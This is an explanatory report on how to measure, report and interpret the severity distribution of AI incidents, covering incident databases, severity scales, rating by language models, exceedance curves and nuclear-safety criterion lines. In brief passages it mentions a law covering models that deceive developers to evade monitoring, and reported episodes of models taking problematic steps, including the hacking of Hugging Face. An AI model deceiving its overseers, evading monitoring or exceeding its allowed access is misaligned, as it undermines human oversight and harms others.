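# How to report and interpret the severity distribution of AI incidents

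## What is the severity distribution of AI incidents?

The severity distribution of AI incidents shows, for any level of harm, the share of incidents that did at least that much harm. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm, such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation or a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Public databases now hold thousands of these incidents. The simplest thing to report about them is how many there are, but a count gives the invented citation and the pedestrian's death the same weight.

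### What counts as an incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly over whether to include events that did no harm. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes them, defining an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. A near harm, or near miss, is an event that could have caused harm but did not, or caused far less than it might have.

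The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines incidents differently. Under its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident must have led to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". Hazards are a looser category than near misses because they can include forecasts. For example, the monitor's entries for 10 November 2026 include a warning from the head of Germany's employment agency that the country may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

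Legal definitions are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents", meaning death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not cover near misses. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Both laws set something like a severity threshold, so a regulator who relies only on mandatory reports will see mainly the upper end of the distribution.

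A second difficulty is deciding what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people. For example, the AI Incident Database has a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. An analyst could instead log each ban as a separate incident. The total harm would be the same, but frequency would be higher and the severity of each incident lower. A severity distribution is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states what was counted as one incident.

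### Who keeps the records

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, which draws on public submissions and published reports. The database's newest entries in September 2026 had numbers up to 1697, which is close to the number of incidents it holds but not an exact count. Its editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. Few people do the work, and the database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with contributing 902 incidents, roughly half the total.

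The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automated. A news platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. OpenAI language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. In November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, although both are meant to cover the whole world. Much of the gap must come from how each record finds and defines its entries, which is a good reason to distrust either total as a measure of harm.

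The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and classifies them with a language model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents. The model rates each incident for 13 kinds of harm on a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic, set out in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. Because the tracker and the database share their entries, agreement between them is not independent confirmation, and both are subject to the biases of voluntary reporting. Smaller or more specialised collections include the AIAAIC Repository and the Political Deepfakes Database.

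AI companies hold private records that may be larger than any of these. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which advanced models took problematic steps, some in internal tests and some in the real world. Most had caused no known real-world harm. Whether that number is alarming depends on how severity is distributed across the episodes, which can't be determined from the count alone.

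### Frequency and severity

Frequency is how often incidents happen. Severity is how much harm one incident did, either in a unit such as deaths or dollars or as a level on a ranked scale. Severity can vary enormously within one database, even though each entry adds one to the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. One concerns a name-reading system that reportedly skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony. Another concerns a cryptocurrency scam of nearly $1 million against a senior in Ontario that used a deepfake video of the politician Mark Carney as bait. A third concerns a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which a purportedly AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part.

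Companies with the same number of incidents can have very different losses. Suppose two companies each log ten incidents over five years, with every loss measured in dollars.

| | Losses, in thousands of dollars | Total | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 150, 250 | $1 million | $100,000 | $85,000 |
| Record B | 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 50, 350, 9,500 | $10 million | $1 million | $20,000 |

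The median is the middle value when the losses are sorted (with ten losses, the point halfway between the fifth and the sixth). It describes a typical incident, and by that measure Record B is much milder. The mean is the total divided by the number of incidents. In Record B it isn't close to any actual loss, since nine of the ten are far below it and one is far above. But the mean reflects the total, which is ten times Record A's, and a single loss makes up 95% of that total. If the record had ended before that loss, Record B's mean would have been about $56,000, and B would have looked like the safer company.

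A distribution keeps the information that the count and the two averages throw away. Let X be the severity of an incident and x any threshold. Then

S(x) = P(X ≥ x)

is the probability that an incident does harm of at least x. To estimate it from a record of N incidents, divide the number of incidents at or above x by N. Four of the ten losses in Record A reach $100,000, so S($100,000) is 0.4 there; in Record B it is 0.2. As x rises, S(x) can only fall or stay level, because a higher bar never lets more incidents over it.

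S(x) contains no time. A company with ten incidents a year and a company with ten thousand could have the same S(x). The missing piece is the rate, the number of incidents per unit of time. For N incidents in T years the estimated rate is λ = N/T, which here is 10/5, or 2 a year, for both companies. Multiplying the two gives the yearly rate of incidents at or above a given severity:

λ(x) = λ × S(x)

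| Severity of at least | Record A, incidents per year | Record B, incidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| $100,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| $1 million | 0 | 0.2 |

Record A is worse at the two lower thresholds and Record B is worse at the highest, so which company has the bigger problem depends on the severity chosen. A graph of λ(x) against x, called an exceedance curve, is the standard way to show all the thresholds at once. The zero for Record A means that no million-dollar loss occurred in five years, which is weak evidence that none could.

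An analyst can divide the number of incidents by years or by exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The choice matters a good deal for the private records. Mills notes that AI companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour yields tens of thousands of incidents. A rising count may therefore reflect more testing and no change in the models.

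### From a rate to a probability

A rate of 0.2 incidents a year means one incident every five years on average, but the gaps between incidents vary. Converting a rate into a probability requires a model of how incidents arrive, usually the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a given average rate λ.

The one formula needed here follows from cutting a period of length t into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λt/n of containing an event. Since the slices are independent, the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the slices get shorter this product approaches exp(−λt), where exp is the exponential function. Whatever probability is left over belongs to the case of one event or more:

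P(at least one event in time t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

For million-dollar losses in Record B, with λ = 0.2, the formula gives an 18% chance of at least one in a year, 63% in five years and 86% in ten. The average over ten years is two such losses, but there is still about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none.

When λt is small, the probability of at least one incident is close to λt itself (18% against 20% in the one-year case), and people often read a low yearly rate as a yearly probability. That reading is inaccurate for common events. Incidents of any size occur at a rate of 2 a year in both records, but the chance of at least one in a year is 86%, not 200%.

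The formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a steady rate, and with AI there is reason to doubt both. Many customers use the same model, so one flaw can cause trouble in many places within days. Booth (2026), in *TIME*, found that reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. The rise could reflect more harm, more attention, or both. Calculations of total harm usually use the compound Poisson model, which also assumes that each event's severity is drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

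### Who uses severity reports

Incident data has several uses, and each depends on severity in a different way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) names preventing repeat incidents, spotting new risks, judging whether safeguards work and estimating risk for insurance.

Regulators have to decide which events companies must report and how fast. The EU gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report other serious incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced models, tied safety incidents to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, before legislators adopted California's definition. A threshold of that kind is a point x on the severity axis, and λ(x) is the number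 of reports the regulator should expect each year. A regulator that sets the threshold too low will get more reports than it can handle, and one that sets it too high may go years without a report to learn from.

A developer has to decide what to fix first and when to stop. Typical incidents matter for deciding what to fix first, because a small but frequent failure can justify a month of an engineer's time. Decisions to stop are more often a response to the most severe incidents. According to Mills, OpenAI was reviewing a series of incidents when it announced in September 2026 a pause in training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. Its chief executive ranked the incidents by severity, with the hacking of an outside company, Hugging Face, at the top.

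Insurers set a premium and a limit on what they will pay. The premium starts from the expected loss per year, which is the rate times the mean: $200,000 for Record A and $2 million for Record B. An insurer who knew only that each company had two incidents a year would have charged them the same premium. If the policy pays at most $1 million per incident, Record A's expected claims do not change, while Record B's fall to $300,000 a year and the company keeps the rest of the risk.

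Researchers deciding what to study may choose a type of harm that is becoming more severe or one that has only just appeared. Other publications then use their findings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists the 2026 *World Disasters Report* and *TIME* among the publications that have drawn on the tracker.

All of these readers need more than a count, and turning a list of incidents into something they can act on raises three questions. First, which format shows the spread of harm most usefully when some records hold dollar amounts and others only labels such as "severe"? Second, how does the tail, the rare and most severe end of the distribution, affect what that format means when one loss in ten can determine the mean and the total? Third, how much of the result still holds if incidents cluster, share a cause or arrive faster every year, so that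 the Poisson process no longer describes them?

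## How is severity measured, and what arithmetic does the scale allow?

A loss in dollars and a level such as "severe" can look alike in an incident record because people usually number the levels from 1 to 5. Only the dollar losses can be meaningfully added, so an analyst should first check which kind of figure the record gives.

### Natural units and levels

A natural unit is a quantity of harm that exists apart from any rating scheme, such as deaths, dollars or people affected. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a scam that took $25.6 million. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, from which researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses. These quantities have a true zero and equal steps. Two losses of $10 million cost as much as one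 of $20 million, so totals and averages are meaningful.

A count in natural units, such as conversations, can still be inaccurate. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tries to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. A language model estimated how many such conversations each entry in the AI Incident Database represented, which gave totals of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries that described the problem in general terms accounted for nearly all of the increase. Using OpenAI's usage figures and other partial sources, the paper also estimates that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

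An ordinal scale avoids this kind of estimate. Its levels are ordered, but the distances between them are undefined. A rater can often tell from a news story that an incident was severe without knowing the loss, and can also rate harms that have no obvious unit, such as damage to democratic norms. But the scale loses detail. If one level runs from $1 million to $100 million, the $25.6 million scam and a $1.1 million scam get the same rating, and nobody can recover the difference from the ratings.

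### The CSET and MIT scales

The best-known severity ratings for AI incidents come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, whose scale builds on work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. An early CSET scheme, documented in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, gave each incident a single overall severity. "Negligible" meant a minor inconvenience or expense, "severe" could mean that a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, and "critical" could mean that many were killed. Two annotators independently classified each incident, rating 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marking 16 as unclear.

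That scheme was poorly suited to measuring actual harm because its definitions of every level above negligible also covered harm that nearly occurred. A fatal crash and a near miss could therefore share a level. The annotators also seem to have applied the scheme unevenly. Eight of the 100 incidents involved a death, but only six were rated severe and at most one was rated critical, so at least one fatal incident must have a lower rating or none.

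CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023) distinguishes tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is observable, such as injury or financial loss, while intangible harm, such as a privacy violation, has no material effect or cannot be observed directly. CSET notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and less noisy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative took its original categories from CSET's taxonomy and added quantifiable criteria for the severity levels.

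The tracker has 13 harm categories. The ten original ones cover physical harm to people, financial loss, damage to property, infrastructure or the environment, violations of privacy, differential treatment of groups, malicious or toxic content, and harm to democratic norms or to human and civil rights. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, harm to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The five severity levels are negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Negligible, rated 1, includes incidents with no reported harm in the category, so a 1 for physical harm usually doesn't mean a small injury.

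*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives numerical criteria for a closely related scale. Its survey of 272 experts about 24 AI risks used levels adapted from CSET and from Simon Mylius, who built the tracker's rating tool. The tracker's thresholds may differ.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
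| Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion |

The levels are very wide. If "severe" physical harm begins where "substantial" ends, at 100 casualties, it extends to 1 million, a ten-thousandfold range. A single death is only "substantial". The financial column also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

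The same level does not represent equal harm in the two columns. The lower bound of "severe" pairs 100 casualties with $100 million, or $1 million per casualty. The lower bound of "catastrophic" pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in, which they rate as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, claims no equivalence between categories and offers the levels only as a relative measure within each one.

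*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It defines six levels by number of deaths, then converts the deaths into equivalent amounts of other harms, such as lost dollars and jobs. An advantage is that readers can see the exchange rate and dispute it. Gomez and colleagues point out that any such comparison involves value judgements, and that thresholds favour harms that are easy to count.

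### How a language model assigns the ratings

The tracker's rating tool, as Mylius described it in April 2025, called a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model read all the reports, summarised the incident and listed the harms. In the second, it rated the severity of those harms from the structured list alone. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision, so a reader can trace an odd rating to its cause.

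There is little published evidence on the tool's accuracy. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few were further off, in some cases because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. Disagreement was more common in the qualitative categories than in those with numbers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and promises an article with the details. In its overview of the tracker, however, it still says that it has not completed a systematic validation study. Until the article appears, the 20% figure is more useful because it gives the size of the error, while matching the agreement between two experts could be excellent or poor, depending on how often experts agree.

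Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a June 2026 tracker export of 1,498 incidents, in which 10 had the top rating for direct financial harm. That count looks implausible, because by the criteria in the table above each of the 10 would have cost more than $100 billion. Either the tracker's threshold is much lower than that or some ratings are wrong.

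Rating errors distort counts most at the top of the scale, where there are few incidents. Suppose a database contains 100 substantial incidents and 10 severe ones, and a model rates a tenth of the substantial incidents one level too high and a tenth of the severe ones one level too low. Ten incidents move up and one moves down, so the database now shows 19 severe incidents instead of 10, even though the error rate is the same in both directions. Anyone using machine ratings to study the worst incidents should have a person check every incident near the top, which is feasible because there are so few.

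### What can be calculated from levels

Because the levels have an order, the share of incidents at or above each level is still meaningful. The median is meaningful too, since it depends only on that order. If the two middle incidents fall on different levels, the analyst should report both. In the export that Giudici and colleagues used, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents had a rating of 1 for direct financial harm, so the median is 1 whatever the other ratings are.

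A mean also requires known distances between levels. Giudici and colleagues note that the labels don't justify treating the steps between adjacent levels as equal, and they use a rank-based variant of the Lorenz curve instead. To see what can go wrong when the steps are treated as equal, suppose a company logs ten incidents in each of two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 6 | 2 |
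| Minor | 2 | 5 |
| Substantial | 1 | 3 |
| Severe | 1 | 0 |
| Share minor or worse | 40% | 80% |
| Share substantial or worse | 20% | 30% |
| Share severe | 10% | 0% |
| Mean with levels scored 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Mean with levels scored 1, 3, 10, 50 | 7.2 | 4.7 |

Severity rose between the two years under the first scoring but fell by about a third under the second. Both scorings preserve the order of the levels, and the ordinal data provide no reason to prefer either. Sums have the same defect. So do the slopes of fitted trend lines, because they depend on the gaps between scores.

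The mean can be written in a way that shows when the choice matters. Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be the scores, in rising order, and let S₂ be the share of incidents at level 2 or above, S₃ the share at level 3 or above, and so on. Then

mean = w₁ + (w₂ − w₁)S₂ + (w₃ − w₂)S₃ + (w₄ − w₃)S₄ + …

Because every bracket is positive, a year with the higher share at every level also has the higher mean under any scoring, and the analyst can call it worse without defending a set of weights. In the example, Year 2 is higher at two levels and lower at the third, so which year is worse depends on how much worse "severe" is than "substantial". Comparing the shares first is quick and would settle many disputes about weights.

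Mean severity levels are still commonly reported. Saeri and colleagues report a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 for two different risks, dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics between developers. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference may not be real, but a reader who saw only the means would miss this possible difference.

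### Reducing several harms to the highest rating

The tracker rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, because one incident can injure people, cost money and expose private data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline* offers a view that places each incident by its highest rating in any category. This is simple, and it keeps a severe harm visible even when the other 12 ratings are negligible. But picking the highest rating assumes that ratings are equivalent across categories, which Mylius declines to claim.

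The highest rating also doesn't show how many categories reached that level. An incident rated 3 in five categories looks the same as an incident rated 3 in one. Gomez and colleagues met this problem when they tested a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response on ten cases. Two of the cases, the use of xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent (about 6,700 an hour at its peak) and psychological harm among chatbot users, scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated them as severe. The procedure could not combine ratings across categories, and it escalated the two cases only because it could group many small events into one.

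The number of categories in which an incident causes harm can change while its highest severity rating stays the same. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in more than one category almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. A chart of each incident's highest rating can't show whether that number grew faster than the total number of incidents.

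A less obvious fault of taking the highest of many ratings is that errors tend to push the result up. Suppose that each category has a 2% chance of a falsely high rating, and that the errors are independent. With ten categories, 18% of incidents would have at least one such rating, and with 13, 23% would. Adding categories can therefore raise the apparent severity of old incidents through error, as well as by capturing harms that had no category before. The June 2026 export had ten categories, so a comparison between it and the current tracker should use only those ten.

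### Severity weights for autonomous-vehicle incidents

Analysts who want a trend in severity often give each level a weight and add up the weights. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, dating from July 2014 to February 2025. It gives negligible incidents a weight of 1, minor ones 3, substantial ones 10 and severe ones 50. There were 33 negligible incidents, 39 minor, 3 substantial and no severe ones, so the weight of 50 had no effect.

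They then fitted one straight line to the monthly count and another to the monthly sum of weights. The slope was 0.006 incidents a month for the count (p = 0.775) and 0.011 for the weighted sum (p = 0.078). The p-value is the probability of a trend at least that strong if there were no underlying trend, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Abraham and colleagues call the weighted-sum result marginal and suggest that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact even though their frequency has stabilised.

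The first reason to doubt this is that the frequency may not have stabilised. Elsewhere in the paper, a regression for count data finds that monthly incidents rose by about 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007). The paper describes the two analyses as not directly comparable because they scale time differently, but rescaling time changes a slope without changing its p-value. A rough check also supports a rise. Over 128 months, with the paper's reported variance of 0.75 for the counts, the standard error of the slope is about 0.002, so a slope of 0.006 is about three standard errors from zero. If the count was rising, the weighted sum would probably have risen too, even if the incidents' severity had not changed.

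Abraham and colleagues chose the weights, modelling them loosely on KABCO, a US scale for crash injuries, but no measurement shows that a substantial incident is ten times as bad as a negligible one. The three substantial incidents' share of the total varies greatly with the choice of weights.

| Weights for negligible, minor, substantial | Total | Share from the three worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (a plain count) | 75 | 4% |
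| 1, 2, 3 | 120 | 8% |
| 1, 3, 10 | 180 | 17% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 723 | 41% |

The last row is no more arbitrary than the third. In the financial column of the Saeri criteria, the thresholds for substantial and severe losses differ by a factor of 100. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the dates of three incidents would largely determine the trend, and the paper gives two different dates for one of them. It lists the incident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian under January 2023 in one place and dates it to October 2023 elsewhere.

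The most serious problem is the field that supplied the levels. It rated impact on national security, which, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, need not match physical harm. Two well-known fatal crashes, involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test vehicle in 2018, are rated neither severe nor substantial, so both must be minor or negligible. The three substantial incidents, which rank above them, are the Cruise case, an incident involving the Waze navigation app during a wildfire, and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software. No choice of weights could have fixed this, and the weighted trend is not evidence that deaths or injuries rose or fell.

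The levels support modest statements about national-security impact. The median incident was minor, 56% were minor or worse, and 4% were substantial. An analyst could track those two shares from year to year without assigning weights to the levels, although three substantial incidents in more than ten years are too few to show a trend.

### What a numerical axis requires

An exceedance curve can show dollars or deaths on its horizontal axis only if the ratings behind it can be converted into those units. Each curve must therefore cover one kind of harm or use an explicit exchange rate between kinds. Every severity level needs numerical boundaries, with no gaps between levels, and the ratings must come from a field that measures actual harm. Near misses can have a separate curve, but they shouldn't be plotted alongside actual harms at the severity they might have reached. For machine ratings,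 the author should also report the error rate at each level, because the overall rate is a poor guide to the error rate at the highest levels.

If those conditions are met, the curve is known exactly at the boundaries between levels and only within limits elsewhere. Suppose a five-year record has eight incidents with losses of $1 million to $100 million, and two with losses of $100 million to $10 billion. The rate of incidents at or above $1 million is 2 a year, and the rate at or above $100 million is 0.4 a year. The rate at or above $10 million is between 0.4 and 2 a year, and the shape of any smooth line drawn between the two known points would be a guess.

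The total is much less certain. The ten incidents cost $208 million if every loss was at the bottom of its band, and nearly $20.8 billion if every loss was close to the top. An analyst who replaces each level with a midpoint gets a single figure, but that figure depends mostly on the choice of midpoint. The actual losses from the two largest incidents are well worth finding.

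## How is an exceedance curve built, read and compared with a limit?

Once severities are in a natural unit, an analyst can plot an exceedance curve, which shows how many incidents a year reach or exceed each severity. Nuclear engineers developed the format in the 1960s and 1970s to assess accidents that could be disastrous but had never happened.

### From Farmer's curve to a definition of risk

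Early reactor studies estimated how bad an accident could be but gave little indication of how often one might happen. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 estimate that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency that then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true probability. One contractor could later say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, and another analysis produced figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

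F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed in 1967 that regulators look at the whole range of possible accidents, each with its own frequency and consequences. He measured severity by the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released and drew a line marking the highest acceptable frequency for each size of release. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, give its slope as −1.5 on logarithmic axes, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times rarer. Farmer made the line this steep because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Later British papers reduced the slope to −1.

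Farmer's line limited each accident separately, so a plant with many different possible accidents just below the line could meet the limit and still be dangerous. A British engineer described a version of this problem in a comment under *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1968, his chief engineer had asked him to optimise a reactor design using Farmer's paper. He found the line impossible to use in its original form and concluded that he had to assess the whole plant and add up every sequence of failures that could damage the core.

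Exceedance curves do this kind of adding up. Wellock reproduces early examples from the reactor manufacturer General Electric, where the risk expert Ian Wall built on Farmer's idea to compare possible reactor sites. The graphs show the yearly probability of exceeding each level of damage, or each number of deaths, at two existing stations and a proposed site near New Rochelle, New York.

Exceedance curves became widely known through the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study used fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into chains of component failures whose probabilities can be combined. It then plotted the frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people, and compared the curves for nuclear power with those for other human-made and natural disasters.

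The comparison strongly favored nuclear power, and critics attacked it. According to the NRC, an outside review praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and faulted the executive summary for ignoring the uncertainty in its probabilities. The NRC disavowed that summary in early 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, so the study's list of scenarios proved more useful than the reassuring probabilities in its summary.

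Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave the format a general definition in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They described risk as a set of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Sorting the scenarios by severity and adding up their likelihoods, starting from the worst, produces an exceedance curve. Kaplan and Garrick argued that the whole curve is the risk, because multiplying probability by consequence equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. When the frequencies are uncertain, they wanted a family of curves instead of one. Wellock notes that Garrick had been more hopeful about a single number in his 1968 dissertation, where he looked forward to a "figure of merit to quantify safety".

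### The formula and the area under the curve

Engineers usually write F(s) for the yearly rate at or above a severity s, which appeared earlier as λ(x). With S for the severity of an incident, the formula becomes

F(s) = λ × P(S ≥ s)

When the severity is a number of deaths, the graph of F is an F-N curve.

The area under the curve also has a meaning. Take a single loss of $350,000 in a five-year record. It adds 0.2 a year to F(s) at every threshold up to $350,000 and nothing at higher ones. On ordinary axes this contribution is a rectangle $350,000 wide and 0.2 a year high. Its area is $70,000 a year, which is the loss spread over five years. Every other incident adds a rectangle in the same way, so the whole area is the total loss divided by the number of years. In symbols, where E[S] is the mean severity,

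∫₀^∞ F(s) ds = λ × E[S]

The area is therefore the expected loss per year. For deaths, which come in whole numbers, the integral becomes a sum, F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on. An accident that kills three people counts once in each of the first three terms, so it adds three deaths to the sum.

### Building a curve from 100 incidents

Suppose a company records 100 incidents in five years and sorts them by loss into tenfold bands. The lowest band, from $10,000 to $100,000, has 60 incidents, and the highest, from $100 million to $1 billion, has one. To get the height of the curve at the lower limit of each band, the analyst counts the incidents in that band and every band above it, then divides by the five years.

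| Loss of at least | Incidents in the band | Incidents at or above | Per year, F(s) | 95% interval for F(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 16 to 24 |
| $100,000 | 25 | 40 | 8 | 5.7 to 11 |
| $1 million | 10 | 15 | 3 | 1.7 to 4.9 |
| $10 million | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.32 to 2.3 |
| $100 million | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.005 to 1.1 |

An analyst who knows the exact losses can rank them from the largest, at rank 1, to the smallest, instead of grouping them into bands. F at each loss is its rank divided by the number of years. The resulting curve has one step per incident.

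Both axes should normally be logarithmic, so that each step of the same length multiplies the value by ten. On an ordinary horizontal axis one metre long and running to $1 billion, the first four thresholds in the table would all lie within the first centimetre. But logarithmic axes make large differences look small, so two curves that seem close together can easily differ by a factor of three.

A straight line on these axes means frequency falls by the same factor for each tenfold rise in severity. In this record, frequency falls by a factor of 2.5 over the first step and by a factor of 5 over the last. When the factor is below ten, as it is in both cases, larger incidents account for more of the total loss than smaller ones. The four incidents in the second-highest band cost at least $40 million in total, and the worst incident cost at least $100 million.

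The intervals in the table show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one if incidents follow a Poisson process. For the single worst incident, the lower limit is about 0.005 a year, the rate at which a company would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or more such incidents in five years. The upper limit is about 1.1 a year, the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or fewer. These limits differ by a factor of 220, compared with 1.5 for the full set of 100 incidents. The curve is therefore least certain at its right-hand end, where readers tend to look first.

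The five intervals are not independent, because the worst incident is counted at every threshold. They will also be too narrow if incidents cluster, and they don't account for incidents that nobody reported or that a rater put in the wrong band.

Because the table gives loss bands rather than exact losses, the area under this curve could be between about $31 million and $306 million a year.

### Common misreadings

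F(s) is the frequency of incidents of severity at least s, not exactly s. In the table, F($1 million) is 3 a year, which includes the five incidents that cost $10 million or more. The rate for the band from $1 million to $10 million is the difference between neighbouring points, 3 − 1, or 2 a year. Adding up the points counts larger incidents more than once, so it gives 32.2 incidents a year when the company had 20.

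Lindell, in *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities*, warned of a related confusion in reactor safety. Some readers mistook boundary curves like Farmer's for probability densities, which describe how likely an accident is to fall within each small interval of severity. A boundary curve marks what somebody is willing to accept and contains no estimate of what will happen.

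Readers can also misread what the axes measure. The vertical axis is a rate, not a probability. Because the horizontal axis is the severity of one incident rather than a year's total, a company can lose more than $10 million in a year without any single $10 million incident. Neither axis is time, so a downward slope doesn't mean that incidents are declining. An exceedance curve always falls or stays level from left to right, even in a company where incidents are becoming more common and more severe.

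The curve also ends at the largest loss in this record, although larger losses are possible. Losses that have not occurred have an observed frequency of zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot show. Whether the curve can be extended beyond that point depends on the shape of the tail.

### Criterion lines in Britain and the Netherlands

A criterion line marks the highest tolerable frequency at each severity. If the exceedance curve goes above the line anywhere, the risk fails the test. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online textbook from Delft University of Technology, gives the usual form, which for n or more deaths is

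F(n) ≤ C / n^a

where C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents with at least one death and a sets the steepness. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −a.

The best-known British criterion is a single point. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy document from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. The figure applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site. It derives from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines and says they may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*,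 separate advice to its inspectors that has since been withdrawn, turned the point into a line by assuming a slope of −1.

The Dutch criterion for industrial installations was a full line, with C equal to one in 1,000 per year and a slope of −2.

| Deaths of at least | British point extended with slope −1, per year | Dutch line with slope −2, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
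| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
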